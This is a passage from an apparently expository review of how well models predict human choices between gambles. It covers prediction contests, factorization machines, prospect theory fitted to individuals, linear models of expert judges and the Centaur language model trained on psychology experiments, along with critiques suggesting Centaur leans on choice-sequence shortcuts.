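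On the test problems from 2015, the error fell to 0.0053. An ordinary network trained only on the raw data had an error of 0.0739, far worse than BEAST's. On the 2018 problems, the new method had an error of 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the contest's winner. Bourgin and colleagues worked after the organisers had published the test data, so these results are weaker evidence than those of a blind entry. They warn that published test sets tend to become unofficial training aids.

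They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. With 1% of the training data, the network that had learned from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that started from random weights. With all the data, the errors were almost equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947, although the network that had learned from BEAST still trained faster.

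Much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. If people in choices13k differ from one another as much as those in the 2018 contest, the average choice of 16 people will have a squared error of about 0.007 (0.11 divided by 16) relative to the true average. Even a model that predicted the true average perfectly would then have about that much error.

Peterson and colleagues (2021) used networks to search for better theories. In expected utility theory, each payoff *x* has a subjective value *u*(*x*), and people tend to choose the gamble with the higher average value. Economists normally propose a formula for *u* and fit a few numbers in it. Peterson and colleagues had a network learn the whole function from the data, with the chance of choosing gamble A given by

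P(A) ∝ exp(η Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of payoff *x*ᵢ, and η measures how reliably people pick the gamble they value more. If A's average value exceeds B's by 1, the chance of choosing A is 50% when η is 0, 73% when η is 1 and 95% when η is 3. The search covers every possible value function, so if the best one still predicts badly, the problem is expected utility theory, not an economist's choice of formula.

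The 2018 winner is now called BEAST-GB, short for BEAST gradient boosting. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested it on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also worked well in experimental settings absent from its training data, where it was more accurate than assuming people would choose as they had in other settings. Models trained on a single dataset often transfer less well.

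Theory therefore seems useful even when data are plentiful, which Bourgin and colleagues' results had put in doubt. The results may differ because a cognitive model prior uses BEAST only to set the network's starting weights, which long training can overwrite, while BEAST-GB keeps BEAST's prediction as one of its inputs.

### From the average to one person

Better predictions of the average choice only slightly improve predictions for individuals. In the 2018 contest, the expected squared error for the next person was about 0.120 with the model that finished 16th and 0.117 with the winner, a reduction of roughly 2%. Perfect knowledge of the average would have reduced it by another 4%. Nearly all of the error came from differences between people and from changes in their choices, which the contest did not ask entrants to predict.

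An average can hide large differences between people, as it did in the first Allais problem. Participants chose the gamble 42% of the time in the first five trials. If each person had independently had a 42% chance of choosing it on every trial, the standard deviation of their individual rates would have been about 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.42, so many people must have stayed mostly with one option. An accurate forecast of the group average would therefore have been wrong for most participants.

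People who keep choosing the same option may not strongly prefer it. They may have picked it almost arbitrarily and then repeated the choice. Plonsky writes in the abstract of a talk about BEAST-GB that initial choices are often idiosyncratic, while repeated choices with feedback are more stable and easier to predict. On this account, a decision that someone faces only once is harder to predict.

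One of a person's biases is also of little use for predicting the others. Among participants in Erev and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between giving rare events too much weight and showing the Allais pattern was 0.0008, and the correlation between loss aversion and caution in a long-shot coin-toss game was 0.07. BEAST reproduces all 14 anomalies in the average choice, but few real people would show all 14.

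BEAST's agents differ from one another, but the model draws these differences at random and does not match any agent to a real person. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which uses BEAST as a benchmark on the 2018 data, keeps the same population-wide settings throughout. The simulated individuals are also unrealistic, repeating their previous choice less than 65% of the time, while real participants did so 87% of the time before feedback and 83% afterwards.

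Erev and colleagues point out that this would be easy to correct. In the basic model, an agent draws a new mental sample before every choice. If some of those random draws happened only once per agent, agents would repeat themselves more and differ more from one another, but the predicted averages would stay the same. Both versions would get the same score in a contest about averages, so telling them apart requires a test on specific people, such as the second track of the 2018 contest.

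## A competition to predict individual people's choices

*2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)*, the call for entries by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, describes a contest with two tracks. In the first, entrants predicted people's average behaviour in unfamiliar problems. In the second, they predicted how specific individuals would behave in familiar ones. The organisers wanted to learn which kinds of model suit each task.

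The organizers randomly picked 30 of the 240 people in one of their experiments as targets, then hid a random five of each target's 30 problems. For each hidden problem, entrants had to predict how often the target chose option B in each of five blocks of five trials, which made 750 predictions in total.

For each target, entrants could see that person's 625 choices in the other 25 problems and the choices of at least 90 other people in each hidden problem. The public dataset, *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, contains 510,750 choices by 686 people, which are all their choices except the 3,750 hidden ones.

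The average-person baseline used only those other people's choices on the same problem and block. Entrants had much more information, so they might have expected to beat it easily.

### Factorization machines

The organisers also wanted a baseline that used the targets' own choices, but they found it surprisingly hard to improve much on the average. After trying many statistical methods, including some based on BEAST, they settled on a factorization machine, a kind of model that online shops and film services use to recommend products.

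Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced the method for data in which most combinations of person and item are missing. When the model knows only who the person is and which item they face, its prediction is

ŷ = *w*₀ + *w*ᵤ + *w*ᵢ + ⟨**v**ᵤ, **v**ᵢ⟩

Here *w*₀ is the overall average, *w*ᵤ is the person's general tendency to score above or below it, and *w*ᵢ is the same for the item. The last term adjusts for how this person responds to this kind of item. To calculate that term, the model gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, **v**, then multiplies the person's list by the item's, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

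In the contest, each item was one block of one problem, and the model predicted how often the person would choose the option with the higher expected value. Suppose people choose it 60% of the time overall, the target chooses it 5 percentage points more often than most, and people in this block choose it 10 points less often than usual. The first three terms then give 55%. If the target's list is (0.5, 0.2) and the block's is (0.4, −0.5), the last term is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.10, which raises the prediction to 65%. For a target with the same general tendency but the list (−0.5, 0.2), the last term is −0.30, which lowers the prediction to 25%.

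The model adjusts the numbers in the lists until its predictions fit the known choices. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance, but one of them might come to reflect a taste for long shots.

Rendle uses films to illustrate why this can work. Alice has never rated *Star Trek*, so there is no direct data on how she would respond to it. But Bob liked both *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, so the model gives the two films similar lists. Alice gave *Star Wars* one star out of five, so the model predicts that she would dislike *Star Trek* too. The contest posed the same kind of problem, with gambles instead of films.

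The contest data suited the factorization machine less well than they seem to, however. Film viewers rate many of the same films, so ratings of one film can help predict ratings of many others. In the contest, each person faced one of several sets of 30 problems, and no problem appeared in two sets. The factorization machine identified people and problem blocks only by label, so it could not use similarities between gambles in different sets. In effect, it could learn how a target differed from other people only from the roughly 120 people who had faced the same set. It also treated the five blocks of a problem as unrelated, although people's choices in them are likely to be similar.

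### The results

Twelve teams submitted predictions, and none beat the average-person baseline. The table gives the scores of the two baselines and of the entries that did not do significantly worse than the winner. The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-person baseline | 0.09399 | 30.7 |
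| Winner | 0.09405 | 30.7 |
| Second place | 0.09415 | 30.7 |
| Factorization machine | 0.09630 | 31.0 |
| Third place | 0.09706 | 31.2 |
| Fourth place | 0.09803 | 31.3 |
| Fifth place | 0.09973 | 31.6 |

The winners, Evan Carter and James Cavanagh, used almost the same method as the baseline. They split the data in ten ways, calculated the average choices in the training part of each split, and kept the averages that best predicted choices set aside for checking. Their predictions for a hidden problem did not depend on how the target person had behaved in other problems.

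Some other teams tried to personalise their predictions. The second-placed team checked whether a target's visible choices resembled the predictions of a variant of BEAST. If so, they used that variant for the target's hidden problems; otherwise, they used the average. The third-placed team used a statistical formula that combined the average with how often the target had chosen the higher expected value in other problems. Neither adjustment improved on the average alone.

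In a survey after the contest, 19 people said they had worked on the second track. On average, they reported spending 85 hours on the contest and trying 29 models, though these figures may include work on the first track because some people had worked on both. Only five of the 19 said they had built a model that beat the baselines, compared with 16 of 24 for the first track.

A typical miss of 31 points is large, equivalent to getting one or two choices wrong in a block of five trials. The first track's winner typically missed by only 7.5 points, but it was predicting averages.

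As in the first track, knowing the average more precisely would have helped very little, because uncertainty about it contributes only about 0.001 to the baseline's error of 0.094.

### How much of the error could be chance

Even a predictor that knew a target's exact tendencies would make errors, because a block contains only five choices. If someone chooses option B with probability *p*, independently each time, the share of B choices in a block has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/5. This is 0.05 when *p* is 50%, 0.032 when it is 80%, and zero when it is 100%.

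This kind of chance could therefore explain at most 0.05 of the baseline's error, slightly more than half. The other 0.044 would come from lasting differences between people, which a good enough personal model could predict.

But choices within a block are not independent. Participants usually repeated their previous choice, and repetition makes chance matter more. In the extreme case, a person picks an option by tossing a coin and then sticks with it for all five trials, so their rate is either 0% or 100%, with a variance of 0.25. Even if someone with no preference repeats their last choice only 70% of the time, their rate has a variance of 0.095, about as large as the baseline's whole error.

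The noise ceiling in this contest is therefore unknown. The organisers could have measured how much of each person's departure from the average was stable by giving the targets the same problems again a week later. A better model might have beaten the baseline if those departures were stable, but otherwise no model could have done much better without seeing some of the target's choices in the hidden problem itself.

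Participants made 750 choices in about 45 minutes, or less than four seconds per choice on average. This pace may have added to the noise.

### Too little data or too many peculiarities

Another possible explanation is that entrants had too little data on each target. The 625 choices covered only 25 different problems, and seeing someone repeat a choice in one problem does little to help predict what they would do in another.

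Whether 25 problems are enough depends on what a model is trying to learn, but they should have been enough to detect a single general trait that mattered much, such as how strongly people favour the higher expected value. A model can estimate such a trait from the target's average departure from other people in the 25 visible problems and adjust its predictions by that amount. Because the estimate contains error, the adjustment helps only if the trait accounts for more than about 1/26, or 4%, of the variation in people's departures from the average.

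Narrower patterns are harder to learn. The program that generated the problems hid the gamble's probabilities in at most a fifth of them, so a target's 25 visible problems would normally include only about five of this kind, and even fewer that also involved a possible loss. A model would have almost no examples from which to learn how each person reacts to unknown odds when they might lose money.

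A target's departures may also be specific to certain problems. Someone might avoid one gamble because its worst payoff reminds them of a recent loss, yet accept a very similar gamble a minute later. If they would avoid the first gamble again next week, the departure is not just noise, but a model could learn it only by seeing their response to that gamble.

This is plausible because different biases are only weakly linked in Erev and colleagues' data. Repeating an arbitrary first choice would have a similar effect, because someone's choices could differ from the average for a whole block without revealing any general trait.

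Researchers have had the same difficulty with logical reasoning. Ragni, Riesterer and Khemlani (2019), in *Predicting Individual Human Reasoning*, set up a separate contest for predicting individual reasoners, noting that most computational models of thinking are based on aggregate data. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020), in *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, then examined why such predictions are hard, using 139 people's answers to 64 problems of the form "All A are B; all B are C". Each problem had nine possible conclusions, and always predicting the most common answer to each problem was right about 45% of the time.

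They also tested two recommendation methods, which received the person's actual answer after each prediction. One gave more weight to people who had answered earlier problems the same way as that person. Neither method was significantly more accurate than predicting the most common answer.

To find out why, Riesterer and colleagues created 256 artificial reasoners that combined four known strategies, then replaced a growing share of their answers with random ones. The methods' performance on these artificial data suggested that close to half of the human answers were effectively indistinguishable from noise. But one method performed better on real people than on the artificial reasoners, which the researchers took as weak evidence that some people reason in similar ways. If so, some of the apparent noise comes from strategies that can't be identified from the answers alone.

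A person's own choices can still help predict what they will do, despite the failure in the gambling contest. In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, Chen, Weng and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy from 70% to 73% by learning a list of numbers for each of 1,205 people. Each person made only 64 choices, but every choice was between a different pair of simple gambles.

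### Later work with the same data

*PsychFM* (Rajan and Miyapuram, 2020) combined a factorization machine with a second model that used psychological features of the gambles, many derived from BEAST. The combination, which weighted the two models roughly equally, had a mean squared error of 0.068, compared with 0.0763 for the factorization machine alone and 0.078 for the second model alone.

These errors are not comparable with the contest's. Rajan and Miyapuram randomly selected their own five test problems per person, and they predicted each person's average over all the blocks of a problem. An average over 25 choices varies less by chance than an average over five. If choices are independent and each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.05.

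They call factorization machines the best existing method for predicting individuals, although the average-person baseline had beaten one in the contest. Their results do not include that baseline, so it is unclear whether the combined model would have beaten it.

Adding the second model may have reduced the error by improving the estimate of how people in general respond, rather than by using better knowledge of individuals. That model received only the features of the gamble, so it made the same prediction for everyone who faced a given problem. Calculating other people's average choice in each test problem would show whether a better general estimate explains the improvement.

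*OptScientist* (2026) also uses the contest data but sets an easier test. It randomly assigns each of the 510,750 choices to training or test data, so a model can learn from a person's other choices in the same problem, which the contest's entrants could not see.

### What 30 students can establish

The contest is good evidence that personal data do not automatically improve predictions. The organisers and twelve teams had hundreds of choices from each target, but none of them made better predictions than the average of other people's choices.

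The competition is much weaker evidence that personal data cannot help. The 750 predictions concern only 30 people, and the five blocks of a problem are not independent tests. The fifth-placed entry's error was 6% higher than the winner's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A test this imprecise could easily have missed a small benefit from personal data.

The participants were also a narrow group, mostly students, with an average age of about 24. They earned about $11 on average and had little reason to hold firm views about abstract gambles with small payoffs. Past behaviour could be far more informative about choices that reflect lasting habits or convictions, such as smoking or voting.

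The contest also did not test whether a person's own past choices would help predict what they would do in a situation that nobody else had faced, where the baseline would not be available.

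## Cognitive and statistical models fitted to one person

To predict what a person will do in a situation that nobody else has faced, a model needs a rule that links features of the situation to what that person does. Psychologists usually start with a general formula for how people choose, then adjust a few numbers in it, called parameters, until the formula matches the person's past choices.

### Fitting prospect theory

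For choices between gambles, the usual formula is cumulative prospect theory. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, use a version with seven parameters. It converts each amount of money *x* into a subjective value:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^α for losses

If α is below 1, an extra euro matters less when the amount is already large. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. When λ is 2, losing €50 counts twice as much as winning €50.

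The theory also converts each probability *p* into a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

A γ below 1 tends to give unlikely outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little, while δ raises or lowers all the weights. Each person has one γ and one δ for gains and another pair for losses. For a gamble with a single prize, the overall value *V* is the weight of the prize's probability times the prize's subjective value. A choice rule then gives the chance of picking gamble A over gamble B:

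P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

The higher θ is, the more reliably the person picks the gamble with the higher value.

In the data that Scheibehenne and Pachur used, the median parameters for gains were α = 0.52, γ = 0.69 and δ = 0.84, with θ = 0.46. For a person with these parameters, a 90% chance of €100 is worth 0.793 × 10.97 = 8.7 and a 10% chance of €1,000 is worth 0.156 × 36.3 = 5.7, so the person has an 80% chance of choosing the first gamble over the second. If α were 0.8 and the other parameters stayed the same, that chance would be 3%.

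To fit the model, a computer compares how probable many different combinations of parameters make the person's actual choices. If the person took the safer gamble, that choice adds −0.22 to the log-likelihood for α = 0.52 but −3.5 for α = 0.8. Over a hundred or more choices, these differences add up and rule out most combinations.

Some combinations of parameters remain hard to tell apart. A higher α enlarges the differences in value between gambles, and a lower θ can largely cancel this out. Scheibehenne and Pachur found a correlation of −0.92 between their estimates of the group's average α and θ. *Measuring the time stability of Prospect Theory preferences* also warns that very different parameters can imply similar preferences. A change in someone's parameters is therefore weak evidence that their preferences have changed.

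### Predicting a second session

*Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012) tested whether fitting a model's parameters to each person improves predictions. In the study, 64 people chose between gambles in two sessions a week apart, with 138 problems in each. Outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200, and participants received a payment scaled to the result of one gamble. Only 38 problems appeared in both sessions, so most of the problems in the second session were new.

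Prospect theory with parameters fitted to each person predicted individual choices better than the same theory with fixed parameters. The fitted version also beat expected value and several heuristics, which are simple rules such as picking the gamble whose worst outcome is better. All the fitted parameters correlated across two sessions.

These competitors did not include the average-person baseline, which no team beat in the 2018 contest. Glöckner and Pachur's result therefore shows that personal parameters improve a theory of choice, but not that the improved theory would beat a survey of what other people chose in the same problems.

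*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) compares prospect theory with quantum decision theory, which borrows mathematics from quantum physics without assuming that anything in the brain is quantum. The data came from 142 people who faced the same 91 pairs of gambles twice. Quantum decision theory predicted choices in the second round significantly better, mostly for gambles with large losses, but the average improvement was small. Kovalenko and colleagues suggest that randomness in people's choices limits how far any model can improve.

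Chance also makes some people look more predictable than others. If a model has a 75% chance of being right on each of 91 independent choices, its accuracy for one person has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The model could easily score 70% on one participant and 80% on another even if the two were equally predictable.

### Borrowing information from the group

Fitting a model to each person separately uses no information from other people's data. Hierarchical fitting estimates the whole group's parameters together and pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when that person's own data are less informative.

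Suppose λ averages 1.3 in a group, with a variance of 0.16 between people, and the estimate from one person's choices is 2.5. With only 14 choices, the error in that estimate might have a variance of 0.64. The best compromise between 1.3 and 2.5 gives the person's own estimate a weight of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2, which puts λ at 1.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.54. With 140 choices, the error variance would fall to about 0.064 and the weight would rise to 0.71.

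| Choices observed | Compromise estimate of λ | Expected squared error, own estimate | Expected squared error, group average | Expected squared error, compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.54 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 140 | 2.16 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.046 |

With 14 choices, using the group average would be four times as accurate as relying on the person's data alone. Hierarchical fitting, which combines the two, is more accurate than either, but only on average across people. For someone whose λ is 2.5, the hierarchical estimate would have an expected squared error of 0.95 after 14 choices, compared with 0.64 for an estimate from their own data alone. Hierarchical fitting improves accuracy for most people partly by moving unusual people's estimates closer to the group average.

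Scheibehenne and Pachur saw this happen when they reanalysed Glöckner and Pachur's data using prospect theory and a rival, the transfer-of-attention-exchange (TAX) model, in which people shift attention between a gamble's better and worse outcomes. People with extreme parameters in one session often had them in the other too, so the extremes were partly real. For θ in the TAX model, the correlation between sessions was 0.74 with separate fits but only 0.29 with hierarchical fits. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013) suggest in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* that hierarchical fitting may help mainly when researchers have little data on each person or the people are very alike.

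Murphy and ten Brincke reached a more favourable conclusion in *Hierarchical maximum likelihood parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. When different combinations of parameter values fit a person's choices almost equally well, they used the group's parameters to choose between them. This made the personal parameters significantly more reliable. The two teams used different fitting methods, which may explain the disagreement.

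The table shows how well each method predicted new choices, based on Scheibehenne and Pachur's results for the TAX model, converted to the average negative log-likelihood per choice. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Basis for predicting the second session | Total over 138 choices, doubled | Per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 191 | 0.69 |
| Average of other people's separate fits | 209 | 0.76 |
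| Typical person, from the hierarchical fit | 151 | 0.55 |
| The person's own parameters, fitted separately | 149 | 0.54 |
| The person's own parameters, fitted hierarchically | 146 | 0.53 |

Using the typical person's parameters gave 40 of the 45 points by which the best method beat a coin toss, so personal parameters added only five. Averaging the separate fits did worse than chance, presumably because it produced overconfident predictions that were occasionally very wrong. For prospect theory, the person's own hierarchical fit scored 141 and the typical person's parameters apparently scored 147. The article's text gives 147 as the score for the average of the separate fits, but this contradicts its conclusion that the hierarchical method did better.

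Scheibehenne and Pachur also measured the average probability that a model gave to the option the person chose. With 138 choices per person, the two ways of fitting were almost equal on this measure. With 14, hierarchical fitting was about 4 percentage points better. Predicting everyone's choices with the group's parameters, estimated from those 14 choices per person, gave an average of 66%. Random parameters from a plausible range still averaged 56%, so the formula itself captures something about how people choose.

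A model that knew each person's exact probability of choosing each option would have an average score equal to repeat consistency, which was 79% in Glöckner and Pachur's data. This figure comes only from the repeated problems, but it suggests that better theories and personal knowledge together could add about 13 points to the 66%.

### Linear models of expert judges

Clinicians and admissions officers often judge hundreds of cases from the same kind of file, so researchers can fit a model to a single expert. A linear model multiplies each item in the file by a weight and adds up the results. For an admissions officer, the items might be test scores, grades and teachers' ratings. The researcher picks the weights that best reproduce the officer's own ratings, without using data on how the applicants later did.

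In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a linear model to each of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The typical model's predictions correlated at 0.77 with its psychologist's ratings. According to Goldberg, a decade of earlier research had shown that linear models predict many kinds of judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allows.

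The 0.77, like a correlation across questions, could be high just because the psychologists rated similarly. Goldberg reports no test of whether a psychologist's own model predicted their ratings better than a colleague's model would have.

Goldberg mainly wanted to know whether the models could diagnose patients better than the psychologists. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than their psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 21 were still more accurate.

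A model can do better than the person it copies because it applies that person's rule in the same way every time. People get tired, bored and distracted, and rate the same file differently on different days. This random variation cannot make the ratings more accurate. Goldberg separates its effects with an equation:

judge's accuracy = *GR*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and *R*ₛ is how well a linear model predicts the judge (0.77). *G* is the correlation between those two sets of predictions (0.68). *C* measures how much the judge picks up useful patterns that no linear formula captures (0.08). The accuracy of the linear model of the judge is *GR*ₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31.

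For the psychologist, the linear part contributes 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the other patterns contribute about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the reported 0.28 because the inputs are averages over 29 people. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains 0.07 from consistency and loses 0.05 from missing the other patterns. This net gain is small enough that it can become a loss, as it did in one of the seven groups of patients, where the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

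Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the random variation and raised accuracy to 0.35. A model of this average was no more accurate, at 0.33, because there was little inconsistency left to remove.

A model of a judge preserves the judge's systematic mistakes. If a psychologist wrongly treats a harmless score as a sign of psychosis, the model will make the same mistake for every patient. A model that predicts better than the judge is also poor evidence that it has captured how the judge thinks. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that linear models predict well even if every item gets the same weight. In Goldberg's data, a formula that added three questionnaire scores and subtracted two others had an accuracy of 0.44, higher than any psychologist or any model of one.

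### The broken-leg problem

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who championed statistical prediction, also pointed out that a formula can leave out a rare fact that decides the case. A formula may correctly give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given evening. If the professor broke a leg that morning, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. It has no entry for broken legs because they were too rare in the past data to receive a weight.

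The same thing can happen to a model of a judge. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses parole board decisions in Pennsylvania. If a prisoner with an excellent record threatened a witness the day before the hearing, a model fitted to the usual entries in the file would predict release, but the board would probably refuse it.

This problem barely shows in average accuracy. If such a fact decides one case in 200, a model that gets all of those cases wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. More data would help only slowly, because the next decisive fact may be unlike any earlier one.

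Experts' ability to notice such facts has rarely given them an overall advantage in predicting outcomes. Meehl's 1954 review found that statistical methods did at least as well as clinicians, even though some of the clinicians had extra information. But when the goal is to predict the clinician, a model that ignores an unusual fact will be wrong whenever that fact leads the clinician to override the usual rule, even if the override was a mistake.

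### Neural networks with a short description of each person

Prospect theory and linear models fix the form of a person's rule in advance. A recurrent network, a neural network that updates an internal memory after each event, can instead learn the form from data. For example, it can learn how someone's next choice depends on their recent choices and rewards. But the network may have thousands of adjustable weights, and one person seldom makes enough choices to set them all.

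Amir Dezfouli and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2019. One network compresses a person's sequence of choices into a short list of numbers. Another turns that list into the weights of a third network, which predicts the person's choices. The shared parts are trained on everyone's data, so the person's own data only has to determine the short list. The three-point gain in accuracy that Chen and colleagues got from a similar list gives a rough idea of how much this can add in simple gambles.

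Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths note in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that several studies have found lower errors with neural networks than with theory-based models. They call scarce data a major obstacle and recommend active learning, in which an algorithm selects the most informative questions to ask next. For example, if a person's first 20 choices fit both a λ of 1.5 and a λ of 2.5, the algorithm would offer gambles for which the two values predict different choices. Bourgin and colleagues found that theory has an advantage with small datasets when predicting group averages, and this advantage should matter even more when all the data come from one person.

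### Outside the fitted task

In Glöckner and Pachur's second session, the new gambles came from the same sets as the old ones. Goldberg's new patients had scores on the same 11 measures as the patients used to fit the models. Neither test shows whether a personal model still works when the situation has a different form.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, found that these parameters vary enormously between studies, and that the best predictors of this variation were details of the experiment and the method of measurement. An estimate of λ, the loss-aversion parameter, may therefore partly reflect the procedure used to measure it, and a model that treats λ as a fixed trait of the person would carry any such error into other settings.

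In *Can prospect theory be used to predict an investor's willingness to pay?*, Erner, Klos and Langer measured people's prospect-theory parameters with standard computer tools and used them to predict which structured financial products each person would prefer. The parameters had little predictive power. A change of subject matter does not explain this failure, because the products involve uncertain gains and losses of money, which prospect theory describes.

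## Language models trained on psychology experiments

Prospect theory describes choices between gambles, but predicting how someone will learn a rule or share money requires a different formula. A language model can take a written description of almost any task, so one model might predict many kinds of behaviour. Binz and colleagues tried this with Centaur, a language model trained on the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments.

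### How Centaur works

Binz and colleagues first wrote out each experiment as text, with one document for each participant's complete session. Each document gives the instructions, then describes, trial by trial, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened. In one gardening experiment, for example, the text describes a tree's leaves and branches, then records that the participant pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points. The full collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making.

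The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on these documents. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added pairs of small matrices beside them. If a layer of the model normally turns an input **X** into **XW**, the altered layer computes

**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂

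Here **W** is the original matrix of weights, **L**₁ and **L**₂ are the new matrices, and α scales their contribution. One new matrix has only eight columns and the other has only eight rows. If **W** had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million weights, while **L**₁ and **L**₂ together would contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the new matrices add 0.15% to Llama's size.

During training, the model predicts each document piece by piece, but only its predictions of the human choices affect the weights. In the gardening example, training penalizes the model for giving the J a low probability but not for failing to predict the description of the tree, so the model learns how people respond to experiments rather than how psychologists write instructions. Training went through the data once and took about five days on one graphics processor. When Binz and colleagues trained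 for longer, the model began to overfit, meaning it learned details of the training data that did not carry over to other data.

### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's predictions by their average negative log-likelihood, or loss. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the option the person chose. A loss of 0.44, for example, corresponds to 64%. This is a geometric average, so probabilities of 90% and 40% would average 60%.

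| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar task, extra option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

In the familiar experiments, Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised cognitive models in all but one case. The test with a new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets, but kept the structure of the task. The test with an extra option used a bandit task with three options, in which people repeatedly choose between sources of reward and learn from the results how good each one is. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Using settings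 fitted to a similar task with two options, the cognitive model did little better than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time.

The extra training helped even with logical reasoning, which Psych-101 did not include, but the typical probability rose only from 15% to 19%. Binz and colleagues had no suitable cognitive model to compare Centaur with, so this test mainly shows that Centaur improves on Llama.

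In all these tests, Centaur's input included every earlier choice the target person had made in the same session. Those choices help prediction because people often repeat their previous choice, as participants in the gambling contest did 83% of the time once they were getting feedback. A rule that ignored the gambles and the person's character, and always gave the previous choice an 83% chance, would have a loss of 0.46 on such data, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Entrants in the contest's individual track could not use this rule because the organisers had hidden every choice in the test problems.

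The comparison with cognitive models also gives Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model to all the training participants together and used the same parameters for everyone in the test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such models to each person. Some of the cognitive models update their estimates of the rewards during a session, but they assume that everybody learns at the same rate, whereas Centaur could in effect adjust to a slow learner after twenty trials. A fairer test would refit the cognitive model to each person's earlier choices before every prediction.

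Centaur can adapt to a person only within one session, because Psych-101 does not link the same person's behaviour in different experiments. Binz and colleagues say that information about individual differences is neglected in the current data, and they want to add details such as age, personality and social background.

### Shortcuts in the sequence of choices

Centaur could score well by continuing patterns in a person's choices without using the task description. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by separating the task description from the history of choices. They found that much of Centaur's advantage came from links between successive choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a task description, but in other tasks it did worse than them without the choice history.

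In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, altering the input in three ways. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction to always choose J, or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

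The test with choices alone is good evidence for a shortcut, at least in two tasks. The other conditions are harder to interpret. Even without the instructions, the gardening text describes each tree and the points it earned, which is enough to work out most of the task. The false instruction is a poor test of understanding because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do. If the record shows someone pressing other keys despite an order to press J, a good predictor should predict that they will keep ignoring it.

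Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it uses some information about the task. The experiments suggest that it uses both this information and the sequence of choices, and that in some tasks much of its accuracy comes from the sequence.

A person's sequence of past choices is legitimate evidence for predicting what they will do next. Someone who has chosen the left-hand option ten times in a row will probably choose it again. But relying on repetition becomes a problem when the situation changes. If the left-hand option starts losing money, a model that expects the person to keep choosing it will be wrong just when they reconsider.

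### Predicting one choice and generating a session

Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session. When Centaur generates a session, each choice it produces goes back into its input, and no human choices correct it along the way.

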